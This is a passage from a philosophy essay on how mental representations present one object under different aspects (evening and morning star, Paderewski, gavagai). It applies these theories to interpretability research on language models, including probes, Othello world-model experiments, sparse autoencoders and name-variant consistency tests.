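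But some differences in role remain after the discovery. In *Cognitive Significance*, Gray imagines Brown, who knows that Bob Dylan is Robert Zimmerman but not that he comes from Minnesota. A speaker tells her either "Dylan is a Minnesotan" or "Zimmerman is a Minnesotan", and then adds, falsely, that Dylan is not Zimmerman. If Brown believes all this, her answer to whether Zimmerman is a Minnesotan will depend on which name the speaker used in the first sentence. The second sentence is the same in both cases, so the first must have affected her differently, even though she still believed that Dylan was Zimmerman when she heard it.

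The last column of the table therefore describes two linked symbols, not one merged symbol. Of the arrangements Millikan considers, this is closest to an equals sign between two names. Functional role thus meets the first requirement on a theory of aspects by explaining what makes Nadia's representations two, both before and after she learns the truth.

### When every new belief changes the role

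When Nadia reads that the evening star has no moons, this changes what her symbol EVENING STAR leads to, and so changes its role. If an aspect is a complete role, she now thinks of Venus under a new aspect. This is the problem of holism again, and it is especially awkward when aspects figure in reasoning. Suppose she reasons that the evening star is a planet, that planets go round the sun, and that the evening star therefore goes round the sun. Accepting the conclusion slightly changes her symbol's role, so the conclusion would present Venus under a different aspect from the premise, as if she had switched from thinking of it as the evening star to thinking of it as the morning star.

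Block points out that two people needn't mean different things just because one takes longer than the other to get from one thought to the next. But it is hard to find a principled way to decide which differences in processing count, as Quine's example of an old American coin illustrates. The coin has an Indian's head on one side and a buffalo on the other, so people call it both an "Indian nickel" and a "buffalo nickel". A novice and an expert both believe that all Indian nickels are buffalo nickels and vice versa. If they then see a coin with the usual head but something else on the back, the novice may decide that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while the expert will say that the coin is a fake. By Quine's measure, the two terms have different uses for the novice and the same use for the expert.

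The novice and the expert differ only in how firmly they hold a belief about coins, which seems irrelevant to how the terms present the coins. Quine's measure also seems too coarse for the expert, who can surely still think of the coin as the one with the head or as the one with the buffalo. Quine admits that the measure can be criticized for letting such background knowledge affect which terms count as synonymous.

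A better reply is to stop comparing complete roles. Gray explains that some philosophers hold that what matters is whether a thinker "trades on identity", that is, treats two thoughts as being about one object without needing a further belief that they are. Millikan describes such thoughts as sharing a middle term. Learning about moons doesn't change which beliefs Nadia can combine directly, so on this view it doesn't give her a new aspect.

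This reply avoids holism by using functional role to explain less. Trading on identity is a relation between thoughts in one mind, so it doesn't determine when two people think of Venus in the same way. It also doesn't explain what either way of thinking is. Gray, in *Minimal Fregeanism*, separates two purposes for which philosophers have used Frege's senses. The sense itself serves one, and two thoughts' having the *same* sense serves the other. Trading on identity serves only the second.

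### Exchanging evening and morning

Second, a theory must explain why EVENING STAR presents Venus as the evening star and not as the morning star. A short proof gives reason to doubt that relations among Nadia's symbols could explain this.

An interpretation *I* gives each name an object and each predicate the set of things it is true of. Let π be a permutation, which is a way of reshuffling objects so that each one takes the place of exactly one other or stays where it is. We can use it to define a second interpretation:

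> *I\**(*n*) = π(*I*(*n*)) for every name *n*
>
> *I\**(*F*) = {π(*x*) : *x* is in *I*(*F*)} for every predicate *F*

Since π never sends two objects to the same place, it follows that:

> *I\**(*n*) is in *I\**(*F*) if and only if *I*(*n*) is in *I*(*F*)

For example, let π exchange Venus and Mars and leave everything else alone. EVENING STAR now stands for Mars. HAS MOONS, which was true of Mars but not Venus, is now true of Venus but not Mars. So "The evening star has moons" is still false.

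The same method works for relations such as "larger than", if we permute pairs of objects. Sentences with "and", "not" and "every" depend on simpler ones, so every sentence keeps its truth value and every valid inference remains valid. Nothing in Nadia's head has changed, so her symbols cause one another as before. She still has the same Frege case, because EVENING STAR and MORNING STAR now both stand for Mars.

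Hilary Putnam made this kind of argument famous. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* summarises his version, in which "cat" might turn out to apply to cherries. Putnam used the argument against a view that he thought made reference radically indeterminate, a result he rejected. He also extended it to possible situations, so that a reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the original. Knowing what Nadia *would* accept in other circumstances therefore doesn't block the argument.

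A two-factor theorist can accept all this, because on that theory something other than inner role determines that Nadia's symbols stand for Venus. But another permutation leaves Venus where it is and exchanges the directions and times that Nadia connects with it:

| Symbol | Usual interpretation | Mirrored interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| EVENING STAR | Venus | Venus |
| MORNING STAR | Venus | Venus |
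| WEST | west | east |
| EAST | east | west |
| SEVEN IN THE EVENING | 7 p.m. | 5 a.m. |
| FIVE IN THE MORNING | 5 a.m. | 7 p.m. |

Venus shines in the west at 7 p.m. in some months and in the east at 5 a.m. in others. The permutation exchanges these two facts, so SHINES can keep its usual meaning. On the mirrored interpretation, Nadia's belief that the evening star shines in the west at 7 p.m. is true, but it represents Venus as shining in the east at 5 a.m.

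Her other beliefs about evenings, such as that she eats dinner then, don't rule out the reinterpretation, because the proof covers all her symbols, including DINNER and EATS. Her inner role gives her two symbols for Venus and connects each with a different set of further symbols, but it doesn't determine which set is about the evening.

### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

Permutations often give symbols bizarre referents. Quine reached a similar conclusion using alternative referents that are present whenever the ordinary one is. In his example, a linguist finds that speakers of an unknown language accept the sentence "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. The natural translation of the word is "rabbit", but it could instead apply to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on the animal. The speakers would accept "Gavagai" on the same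 occasions in each case.

Pointing can't settle whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part", because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one. The linguist could try asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, while pointing first to an ear and then to a foot. If the answer is yes, "gavagai" seems to mean "rabbit", since an ear isn't a foot. But the linguist has to translate the word for "same" too, and it could mean "belongs to the same rabbit as". The answer would then be yes even if gavagais were rabbit parts. Counting has a similar problem, because the words for "one" and "two" could be used to count the rabbits that the parts belong to.

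Words such as "same" and "one" have definite roles in reasoning, but Quine argues that these roles do not settle how to interpret "gavagai". The interpretation of these words can vary together with that of "gavagai" while the pattern of inferences stays the same. Similarly, when Nadia thinks that the evening star she sees tonight is the same one she saw yesterday, her symbol for it could apply to stages of Venus if SAME meant "is a stage of the same planet as".

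### Adding perception and movement

The functional role described so far consists mostly of relations between Nadia's symbols, but it also includes their connections to what she sees and does. WEST occurs when she is facing west, and a decision to look WEST turns her body that way. On the mirrored interpretation, she would think that she was looking east at five in the morning while she stood facing west at seven in the evening. If symbols that perception regularly triggers have to stand for what triggers them, these connections rule out the mirrored interpretation.

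Putnam answers that the statement "a symbol must stand for what causes it" is a further piece of theory, and that a permutation can reinterpret the word "causes" so that this statement comes out true along with everything else. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that an interpretation has to satisfy the constraint itself, not just make a statement of it true. West must really cause WEST, whatever anyone takes "causes" to mean. Lewis grants that a sceptic can win the debate by continuing to ask how the words in this reply got their reference, but the reply may still be correct.

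Links to perception and movement help only if they are long-armed, meaning that they reach beyond the body. A signal in Nadia's optic nerve gives her a direction, west or east, only because of what lies outside her. The part of these links outside her body is the kind of relation that indication accounts describe. Someone who agrees with Searle that only consciousness fixes aspects would appeal to experience rather than to such relations. Block mentions a mixed theory of roughly this kind, in which words for sensory qualities get their meaning from experience and other words get theirs from their relations to those words.

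Indication and role do more together than either does alone. Indication can connect WEST to the western sky and DUSK to the end of the day, and role connects EVENING STAR to both symbols even when the planet isn't in view. This combination can meet the second demand in her case.

It also handles the case of the thirsty man reasonably well. His symbol WATER leads to thoughts of taps, lakes and drinking, while H2O leads to thoughts of hydrogen. Indication can fix the content of the hydrogen thoughts separately, because hydrogen occurs in many other things. The two symbols can then present the liquid in different ways.

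But outward links bring a difficulty, because what causes a symbol and what a thinker infers from it can match different things. Wallis describes Bob, who grows up on a planet where the only water is heavy water, D2O. Suppose he comes to believe that water is H2O and that he lives on a different planet, with only H2O on its surface. His symbol could stand for D2O, which would make him wrong about its chemistry, or for H2O, which would make him wrong about what is in his glass. A theory of roles has to specify how much each link counts to decide between these.

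A symbol's links to the world don't rule out Quine's alternatives either. Kriegel notes that a person's brain seems to have the same causal and informational relations to rabbits as to undetached rabbit parts. The case of the man who wants water is different, because his two concepts are linked to different concepts. In the rabbit case, the person has only one symbol, and the question is what it applies to.

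### Mistakes and natural interpretations

The third demand is to explain how a representation can be wrong. If Nadia sees Jupiter in the west and thinks "There's the evening star", her tendency to make this mistake is part of how she uses the symbol. As Block acknowledges, actual roles include such tendencies, so a theory has to say which parts of a role are mistakes.

One proposal is to choose the interpretation that makes as many of the thinker's beliefs true as possible. Lewis explains why this works for a few words at a time. A detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things, and the name then refers to whoever did them. The detective could still be wrong, because perhaps nobody did them. But this method requires the detective's other words to have referents already. If every word in the language gets its referent this way at once, nearly any consistent set of beliefs will be true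 on some interpretation, so almost no beliefs will be mistaken.

Nadia's case illustrates the problem. Before she talks to the astronomer, she believes that the evening star is a planet, that the morning star isn't, and that they are two objects. If EVENING STAR stood for Mars and MORNING STAR for the star Sirius, all three beliefs would be true. She would then have made no mistake about Venus, and there would be no Frege case to explain.

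Lewis concludes that something besides the thinker's beliefs must limit which interpretations are allowed, and he favours a limit that comes from the things referred to. Some classes have members that are really similar, and others are arbitrary collections. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, which is more natural than the class of green things, and all three are far more natural than a miscellaneous list. The best interpretation balances how natural the referents are against how many beliefs it makes true. Unnatural referents remain possible, and Lewis himself refers to an object made up of some coffee, some ink, a sparrow and a shoe.

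Naturalness works well against the permutation of Venus and Mars, which made HAS MOONS true of Venus, Jupiter and others but not of Mars. Nothing important unites those bodies. Naturalness also helps with Quine's rabbits, at least if a whole animal has a more natural boundary than an arbitrary part of one. But west is no more natural than east, so the mirrored interpretation remains. Mars and Sirius are also no less natural than Venus, so naturalness alone doesn't restore Nadia's mistake. To restore it, we need the fact that light from Venus produced both of her symbols.

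Either way, the explanation of error comes from outside her inner role. Role helps explain which representation is mistaken when she sees Jupiter, since she applies EVENING STAR and then reasons with it. It can also explain how she corrects herself, for example when she later sees Venus beside Jupiter. But the symbol was true of Venus and not of Jupiter all along, and that depends on more than its role.

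### One name with two roles

The roles discussed so far have belonged to different names. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) describes a case with only one name. A man called Peter hears of a famous pianist called Paderewski and accepts "Paderewski had musical talent." Later, among different people, he hears of Paderewski as a Polish prime minister. This is the same man, but Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he decides that two men had the same name and accepts "Paderewski had no musical talent."

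In English, the name "Paderewski" has a single role when it refers to the pianist. If roles belong to the words of a public language, Peter uses one word with one role in both sentences, and seems to contradict himself. The natural reply is that roles belong to symbols in the mind. Peter has two symbols that he pronounces the same way, and he uses one in conversations about music and the other in conversations about politics. The same reply applies to words for kinds. Kripke points out that someone can learn "furze" and "gorse" separately and wonder whether they name the same plant, although people normally regard the words as synonyms.

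Distinguishing two symbols explains Peter's reasoning but doesn't settle how to report his beliefs. Kripke argues that the usual principles for reporting beliefs, applied to everything someone like Peter says, imply that he believes a contradiction that logic alone should have revealed to him. Ignoring some of what he says, Kripke argues, gives equally implausible results. He contrasts this with Quine's "gavagai" problem, where several translations seem equally good, whereas every available report seems wrong in cases like Peter's. A role theorist can reply that the difficulty is in the reports, and that a description of Peter's two symbols leaves out nothing about his state of mind.

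Pierre, who believes that "Londres" and "London" name two cities, is a harder case. In one version, he has never seen London. He learned in French that Londres is the largest city in England and contains Buckingham Palace, and later learned the same facts about London in English. Although only one city fits these facts, he need not infer that Londres is London, because he can also suppose that "Angleterre" and "England" name two countries, each with its own palace. One could try to replace all these names with descriptions that contain no names, but Kripke knows of no convincing reason to think that this is always possible.

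Suppose Pierre has no opinion about whether London is pretty under either name. His French and English symbols then form two networks with the same pattern, and swapping each French symbol with its English counterpart would change only the sounds of the words. For Peter, even the sounds are the same, and he could in principle know of each supposed Paderewski only that he was a famous Pole. Yet each man has two representations, because he doesn't trade on identity between them.

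Some philosophers conclude that an aspect requires nothing more than this. In *Relational Approaches to Frege's Puzzle*, Gray calls them relationists, and distinguishes those who count the relation between two thoughts as part of their meaning from those who treat it as a matter of form. In his example, Xavier believes that Dylan is a musician and that Zimmerman is from Minnesota, while Wyatt believes that Dylan is a musician and that Dylan is from Minnesota. Both ascribe the same properties to the same man, but only Wyatt's two beliefs represent him as one person. Relationists claim that two of a person's attitudes could be exactly alike in themselves and differ only in such relations. In *Indistinguishable Senses*, Gray doubts their argument for this claim, partly because they haven't made clear what it means for attitudes to be alike in themselves.

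Relationism explains well how many representations Pierre has. It is less clear that he has two *ways* of thinking of London, since both of his symbols present it as the largest city in England, with the same palace in it. A relationist can say that there is nothing more to explain, which is plausible for Pierre but not for Nadia. One of her symbols presents Venus as a light in the west after sunset and the other as a light in the east before dawn, and this difference would remain even if she learned that the two lights were the same planet.

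## How the two approaches are applied to artificial neural networks

Researchers who study an artificial neural network can test for indication and functional role directly, because they can record every activation, rerun the network on a slightly different input, and overwrite activations halfway through a computation. A biologist who wants to know what the ewe's state D responds to has to work with the animals that happen to pass the ewe's field.

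Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that theories that explain content in natural terms have converged on two conditions. The information condition, which is the central idea of indication accounts, requires an internal state to carry information about what it supposedly represents. The use condition requires the system to rely on that information in its later processing and behaviour, so it covers the part of a functional role that consists of the state's effects.

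### Probes and interventions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. After "The keys to the cabinet", it should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Researchers can use a small classifier, called a probe, to test whether the activations at some layer carry information about the subject's number (singular or plural). They label a few thousand sentences, record the activations each one produces, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. Then they try the probe on sentences that were not in its training set.

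Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains why a successful probe is evidence of information. Let H(*Z*) be the uncertainty about the property *Z* before anyone looks at the activations *h*, and let H(*Z* | *h*) be the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is the difference between them. A probe's average loss *L* measures how bad its predictions are, and on average it can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains. So:

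> I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*) ≥ H(*Z*) − *L*

If half the sentences have singular subjects, H(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about the subject's number. A high loss doesn't show that the information is missing, since a different kind of probe might find it.

Probing relies on a looser notion of information than Dretske's, which required certainty. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that in some looser senses a state can carry information even when it is wrong. But a looser standard is also easier to meet. Activations preserve nearly everything about the input, so a powerful enough probe could work out the answer by itself. To guard against this, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, or on scrambled labels, and check that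 it does much worse than the original probe.

Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain the information, which the network might never use. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly. For example, erasing information about grammatical number makes a language model worse at choosing verbs that agree with their subjects.

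### The Othello experiments

The best-known use of both methods began with the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games, each written as a list of moves such as "E3". The model was trained only to predict the next move, and it received no rules or pictures of a board.

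After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves. On games that included that opening, this copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. A more flexible, non-linear probe was wrong on 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong on about 26%. The trained model's activations therefore carried information about the board.

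To test the use condition, the researchers edited the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the model's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The edited model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model's predictions on the same measure. An edit that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce the right new moves.

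In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found why the linear probes had failed. When they trained linear probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. If one direction in the activations has the value +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, a black disc gives +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, so no threshold along this direction picks out the black discs. Multiplying this value by another that is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's would recover the colour, but a linear probe can't multiply two values. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner in the model's representation by adding a multiple of the right direction to the activations, and this edit left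 only 0.10 errors per position.

This looks like a small case of representing an object under an aspect. The same disc is black and belongs to the player to move, and the model's activations seem to represent it as belonging to the player to move. Information partly explains this. On any one turn, the black discs are exactly the discs of one player, but over a whole game, being black and belonging to the player to move don't always go together, just as being a ball and being plastic didn't once the toddler's playroom had wooden balls in it.

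But the information in the activations doesn't determine whether the model represents pieces by owner or by colour, because the non-linear probe showed that the activations carry information about colour too. Nor can information distinguish belonging to the player to move from a clumsier property that is necessarily coextensive with it, being black on Black's turn or white on White's. The way the model uses the information favours the simpler description. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of ownership, and some of the model's components draw only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's.

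A program generated the games, so no physical discs were ever on any board. The moves so far also determine the position, so "there is a black disc on E4" is necessarily coextensive with some long description of the list of moves. Despite this, an experiment by Li and colleagues counts against the view that the model represents only lists of moves. They edited activations to match positions that no legal game can reach, and the model's predictions still fitted the altered board, with 0.06 errors on average. No list of legal moves leads to such a position, so that view gives no reason to expect these predictions.

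The use condition can hold to a degree. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often identified the legal moves before the layer at which the whole board could be read. Editing the board representation still changed the model's predictions in that half of the game, so it presumably has more than one way to find a legal move. Millière and Buckner cite later work suggesting that the model relies on many local rules, some of which conflict, rather than one consistent procedure. Still, the basic result extends beyond one small model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and recovered the layout of the board with up to 99% accuracy.

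### Harding's criteria

Harding adds a third criterion to information and use: the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. She describes an ideal experiment for each criterion, which real experiments can approximate.

Researchers test whether a model has information about a property by looking for a successful probe. They test whether the model uses that information with an "ablation", which makes every plausible probe for the property less certain without affecting probes for other properties. If the model uses the information, its performance should then get worse in the expected way. For example, suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% after "The man with the children". Removing information about number should make "is" and "are" about equally probable. If the model switches to "was" instead, the ablation has disturbed something other than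 number.

Her example of misrepresentation is an imagined error by BERT, an early language model, in judging whether sentences are grammatical. BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and one possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers would change the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving everything else the same. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the explanation is probably right. If the activations carried no information about parts of speech, BERT would not be misrepresenting the word's part of speech, because it would not be representing it at all.

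The test assumes a correct answer against which the state can be judged. Harding stipulates the task, and the task determines that answer. Millière and Buckner want a theory to determine it, usually by appeal to what training selected the state to do. Others would drop the misrepresentation criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defends an account without it, arguing that a test for whether something is a representation needn't mention misrepresentation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider the criterion redundant for their purposes. An experiment like the one on "waltzes" is still worth doing, because it can show that a particular state caused a particular error.

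None of these experiments separates properties that always occur together. If researchers label samples by whether they are water and then by whether they are H2O, every sample gets the same label both times, so training produces the same probe. An ablation defined by that probe removes both properties. Harding accepts that when no intervention can change one property without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. The earlier derivation about equal probabilities therefore also applies to her criteria.

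The disjunction problem also arises for neural networks. Researchers have found that large models with different designs and training data arrange their activations in similar ways, so that if one model treats two inputs as similar, the others do too. Some conclude that the models are converging on the structure of reality. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) reply that this agreement doesn't settle what the models represent, since they can share the same ambiguity between "dog" and "dog or horse".

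### From concepts to beliefs and goals

We can find a representation of loans in a bank's model without knowing what the model does with it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers contrasts a system that believes banks often refuse loans to some group with one that has this as a goal. Both would contain representations of the group, loans and refusal. He calls the attempt to identify whole beliefs, goals and similar states "propositional interpretability". Its ideal product is a thought log, a running list with entries such as "Goal: I win this game of chess".

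Current methods supply parts of such a log. Probes can find whole propositions as well as single concepts, as they did with the discs in Othello. But researchers have to choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true, which is hard almost everywhere outside board games. Probes also work better for states like beliefs, which are supposed to match the facts, than for goals, which can be about things that aren't yet true.

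Causal tracing relies almost wholly on how a model uses its activations. Researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it outputs "Paris". They corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gives this answer, then restore the original activations one layer at a time to see which ones bring it back. Retraining the layer that matters most can make the model output "Rome", and even advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. These outputs suggest a changed belief, but the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit may have changed its response to certain words more than a belief about a building.

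A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to re-express a model's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers who use one don't have to choose what to look for. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder with 34 million units to the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit was active mainly for text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model's responses constantly mentioned the bridge. This is evidence that the unit carried information about the bridge and that the model used that information, although other bridges sometimes activated the unit too. Just under half of the units seemed to have an interpretation.

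Most of these units correspond at best to concepts, and some don't correspond even to those. One was active when the model flattered its users, but a person can be a flatterer without having the concept of flattery. A list of active concepts also leaves out how they fit together, since "Greg", "Maria", "Italy" and "France" could all be active whether it is Greg or Maria who lives in Italy. Researchers have had some success in recovering this structure. They found that language models can mark which items belong together with matching values in one part of the activations, and they used this to read off statements such as that Greg lives in Italy.

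Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for calling an internal state a belief. The state should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, be decodable by the same method across different topics, and be used by the model. When Herrmann and Levinstein tested popular probes for truth, some did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on. Such a probe might, for instance, have learned to recognise plain positive sentences like those in Wikipedia instead of true ones.

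Chalmers's account of goals starts from the principle that, roughly, a system has a goal if it acts in ways that would achieve that goal if its beliefs were true. Inferring a goal from behaviour therefore requires some idea of what the system believes, including how it identifies the things it is dealing with.

### What kind of content language models have

Philosophers disagree widely about whether language models represent anything outside language. Most of them are not trying to explain aspects, and an answer might establish that a model's word or state is about Venus without explaining how it presents Venus as the evening star.

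Piantadosi and Hill (2022), as summarised by Millière and Buckner, apply the functional-role approach. They argue that many meaningful terms, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", don't stand for any clear thing in the world and get their meaning from their relations to other concepts. People reveal these relations when they write, so a model could learn them from text alone. Critics doubt that statistical relations between words amount to inferential roles. Block's functional roles also begin with perception and end in action, and a text-only model has neither.

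If the argument succeeds, it provides the kind of differences that aspects require, since "evening star" and "morning star" appear alongside different words in text. But it doesn't determine which object the terms represent, because the reinterpretations that exchanged west and east in Nadia's symbols would work just as well on a network of roles learned from text. Harding notes that content about the world would require a two-factor theory or long-armed roles.

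Mollo and Millière apply a form of teleosemantics in which training takes the place of evolution. They accept that learning to predict the next token doesn't give a model's states the function of carrying information about the world. But many developers train their models further on human judgments of which answers are better, and the judges prefer true answers. Mollo and Millière argue that this further training gives some states a function that concerns the world, because it keeps states that help to produce true answers.

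Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, shows with an example why the kind of training matters. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard yet. A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. A function acquired from training that rewards true answers can therefore determine which fact a state is about. It can't determine the aspect, because an answer about water is true exactly when the same answer about H2O is true, so the training rewards both equally.

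Williams focuses on structural correspondence, in which relations among a model's states mirror relations among things in the world. Researchers have found, for example, that words for similar colours produce similar activations. Such correspondences are too common to establish content by themselves, so Williams also requires that the model's processing be sensitive to the internal relations and that its success depend on how well they match the external ones. The colour correspondence might not meet these requirements if the model relies only on patterns in how people use colour words, and those patterns happen to match the similarities between colours.

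One experiment comes closer to passing. Researchers found that a model answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a certain vector to its activations. Adding the same vector while the model was processing China pushed it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is at best part of the explanation.

A structural account can accommodate aspects. A model could have two points for Venus, one related to its points for dusk and the west, and the other to its points for dawn and the east. But an interpretation that swaps dusk with dawn and west with east would fit this structure too.

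In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that a model's words may get their reference from the people who used them earlier. They imagine a man called Luke whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence that falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he still refers to Peano, because the history of the name leads back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would have no such connection to him. A language model trained on the sentence seems closer to Luke than to the ants, provided it counts as part of the community that uses the name.

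This theory explains only which object a word refers to. It does not distinguish "Hesperus" from "Phosphorus", because the histories of both words lead back to Venus. It also applies to the words a model produces, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether the model itself refers to anything.

Kripke thought that someone who learns a name from another person must intend to use it for the same thing as that person. Koch argues that a language model's design can replace this intention, because developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think nothing can replace it. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says it is a bat. She means the animal, but the object is a piece of sports equipment. Her statement seems false, although everyone around her would naturally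 take "bat" to mean the equipment, which would make the statement true. They conclude that her intention fixes what "bat" means, and that a system without intentions produces only shapes that people can interpret.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack even implicit intentions, partly because "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. This is true when a word enters the model, but as Millière and Buckner explain, later layers revise each word's vector in light of the surrounding words, so the vectors for the two meanings can become quite different. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that a difference between vectors isn't an intention. If they are right, a model's output has an object and an aspect only in the minds of its readers.

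The remaining positions rely on the ordinary practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires. Cappelen and Dever argue that people reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and should trust this ability with language models too. Answering a question involves having beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that a model answers questions should accept that it has both. Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that models have internal representations, but consider it debatable whether these amount to stable beliefs, because the models' answers vary so much with the wording of a question.

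Ordinary belief reports are sensitive to aspects, so this approach attributes aspects along with beliefs. If a model consistently output "The evening star is a planet" and "The morning star is not a planet," we would describe it much as we describe Nadia. That would be a reason to attribute two ways of thinking of Venus to the model, but the practice of attributing beliefs doesn't explain what in the model makes them distinct.

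### Protecting the account owner

Suppose a bank's agent, built on a language model, has the goal of protecting the account owner. The owner logs in as user 4471 from a new phone in another country. Someone has stolen her card details, and she wants to move her savings to a new account before the thief can take them. But nothing in the agent's processing connects user 4471 with the customer who opened the account, so the agent freezes the account and locks her out.

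An analyst at the bank who knows about the goal might have reasoned like this:

1. The agent has the goal of protecting the account owner.
2. The account owner is user 4471.
3. So the agent has the goal of protecting user 4471.

Line 3 is true if it means only that the person the agent aims to protect is in fact user 4471. But the analyst would be wrong to predict from it that the agent will help her. By Chalmers's principle, the lockout even counts as evidence for the goal in line 1, because if user 4471 were a thief, locking her out would protect the owner. An entry in a thought log would therefore have to use the right description, since "protect the account owner" and "protect user 4471" refer to the same woman but lead to opposite predictions about what the agent will do.

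A probe could easily confuse a state that registers threats to the account owner with one that registers threats to the person logged in. Suppose researchers train a probe on 10,000 recorded sessions to find the first state. In 9,990 of them, the person logged in is the owner, so whatever threatens one threatens the other. A probe that had found the second state instead would still be right about the owner in at least 99.9% of the sessions. In the other ten, somebody else had logged in with a stolen password, and the researchers would need many more sessions of that kind to tell which state the probe had found.

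Next they could check how the agent represents user 4471 herself. If probes confidently classify her as someone other than the owner, the agent misrepresents her. If they find no information either way, the agent may simply lock out anyone it can't identify. In both cases, the researchers could edit the activations to link her with the account owner and run the session again. The result would help them to decide between explanations that the lockout alone leaves open:

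| Possible explanation of the lockout | What the agent does once the link is in place | What the bank should fix |
|---|---|---|
| It aims to protect the owner but doesn't represent user 4471 as the owner | Helps her to move the money | How it identifies people |
| It aims to protect the owner but represents every transfer to a new account as harmful | Still freezes the account | What it represents about transfers |
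| It aims to keep money in the bank | Still freezes the account | Its goal |

If the explanation in the top row is correct, training the agent to stop locking people out could make matters worse, since it might weaken a goal that didn't cause the problem. The goal also doesn't guarantee that the owner is safe. If a thief logs in with her password from her usual phone, and the agent represents him as the account owner, it will help him empty the account.

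## What language models do with two names for one object

The bank's agent protected a woman under one description and locked her out under another. Researchers have run simpler tests on real language models by asking about the same person under two names. The DJ David Guetta, for example, also uses the name Jack Back. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked the model Pythia-12B for his occupation under each name. It output "DJ" for David Guetta and "actor" for Jack Back.

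This resembles Nadia's claim that the evening star is a planet and the morning star isn't. But Nadia has two representations of Venus, and Pythia's answers don't show that it has two of Guetta. It may have no information about Jack Back at all, so that "actor" was a guess. Or it may have a single representation of Guetta that the less familiar name often fails to activate.

### Changing only the name

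Nishida and colleagues built a set of questions called RedirectQA to measure how often this happens. Wikipedia's redirect pages take a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*, and many of these pages are labeled by type of name. The researchers turned each of 14,672 facts from the public database Wikidata into questions that differed only in the name, using the article's title in one and a redirect in another. This gave them 15,888 pairs of names.

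They tested 13 models. Ten came from families with public training data (Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2) and had between 0.4 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The others were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 30B and GPT-4o-mini. In all these groups, a change of name sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one, and the type of name made a difference:

| Type of variant | Pairs (some count under two types) | Example | Consistency |
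|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | 4,928 | J. M. Coetzee, J M Coetzee | Highest |
| Common errors | 2,884 | Stan Coveleski, Stan Covaleski | Generally in between |
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 8,667 | David Guetta, Jack Back | Lowest |

Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Longer versions of a name were easier, possibly because they share words with the usual name.

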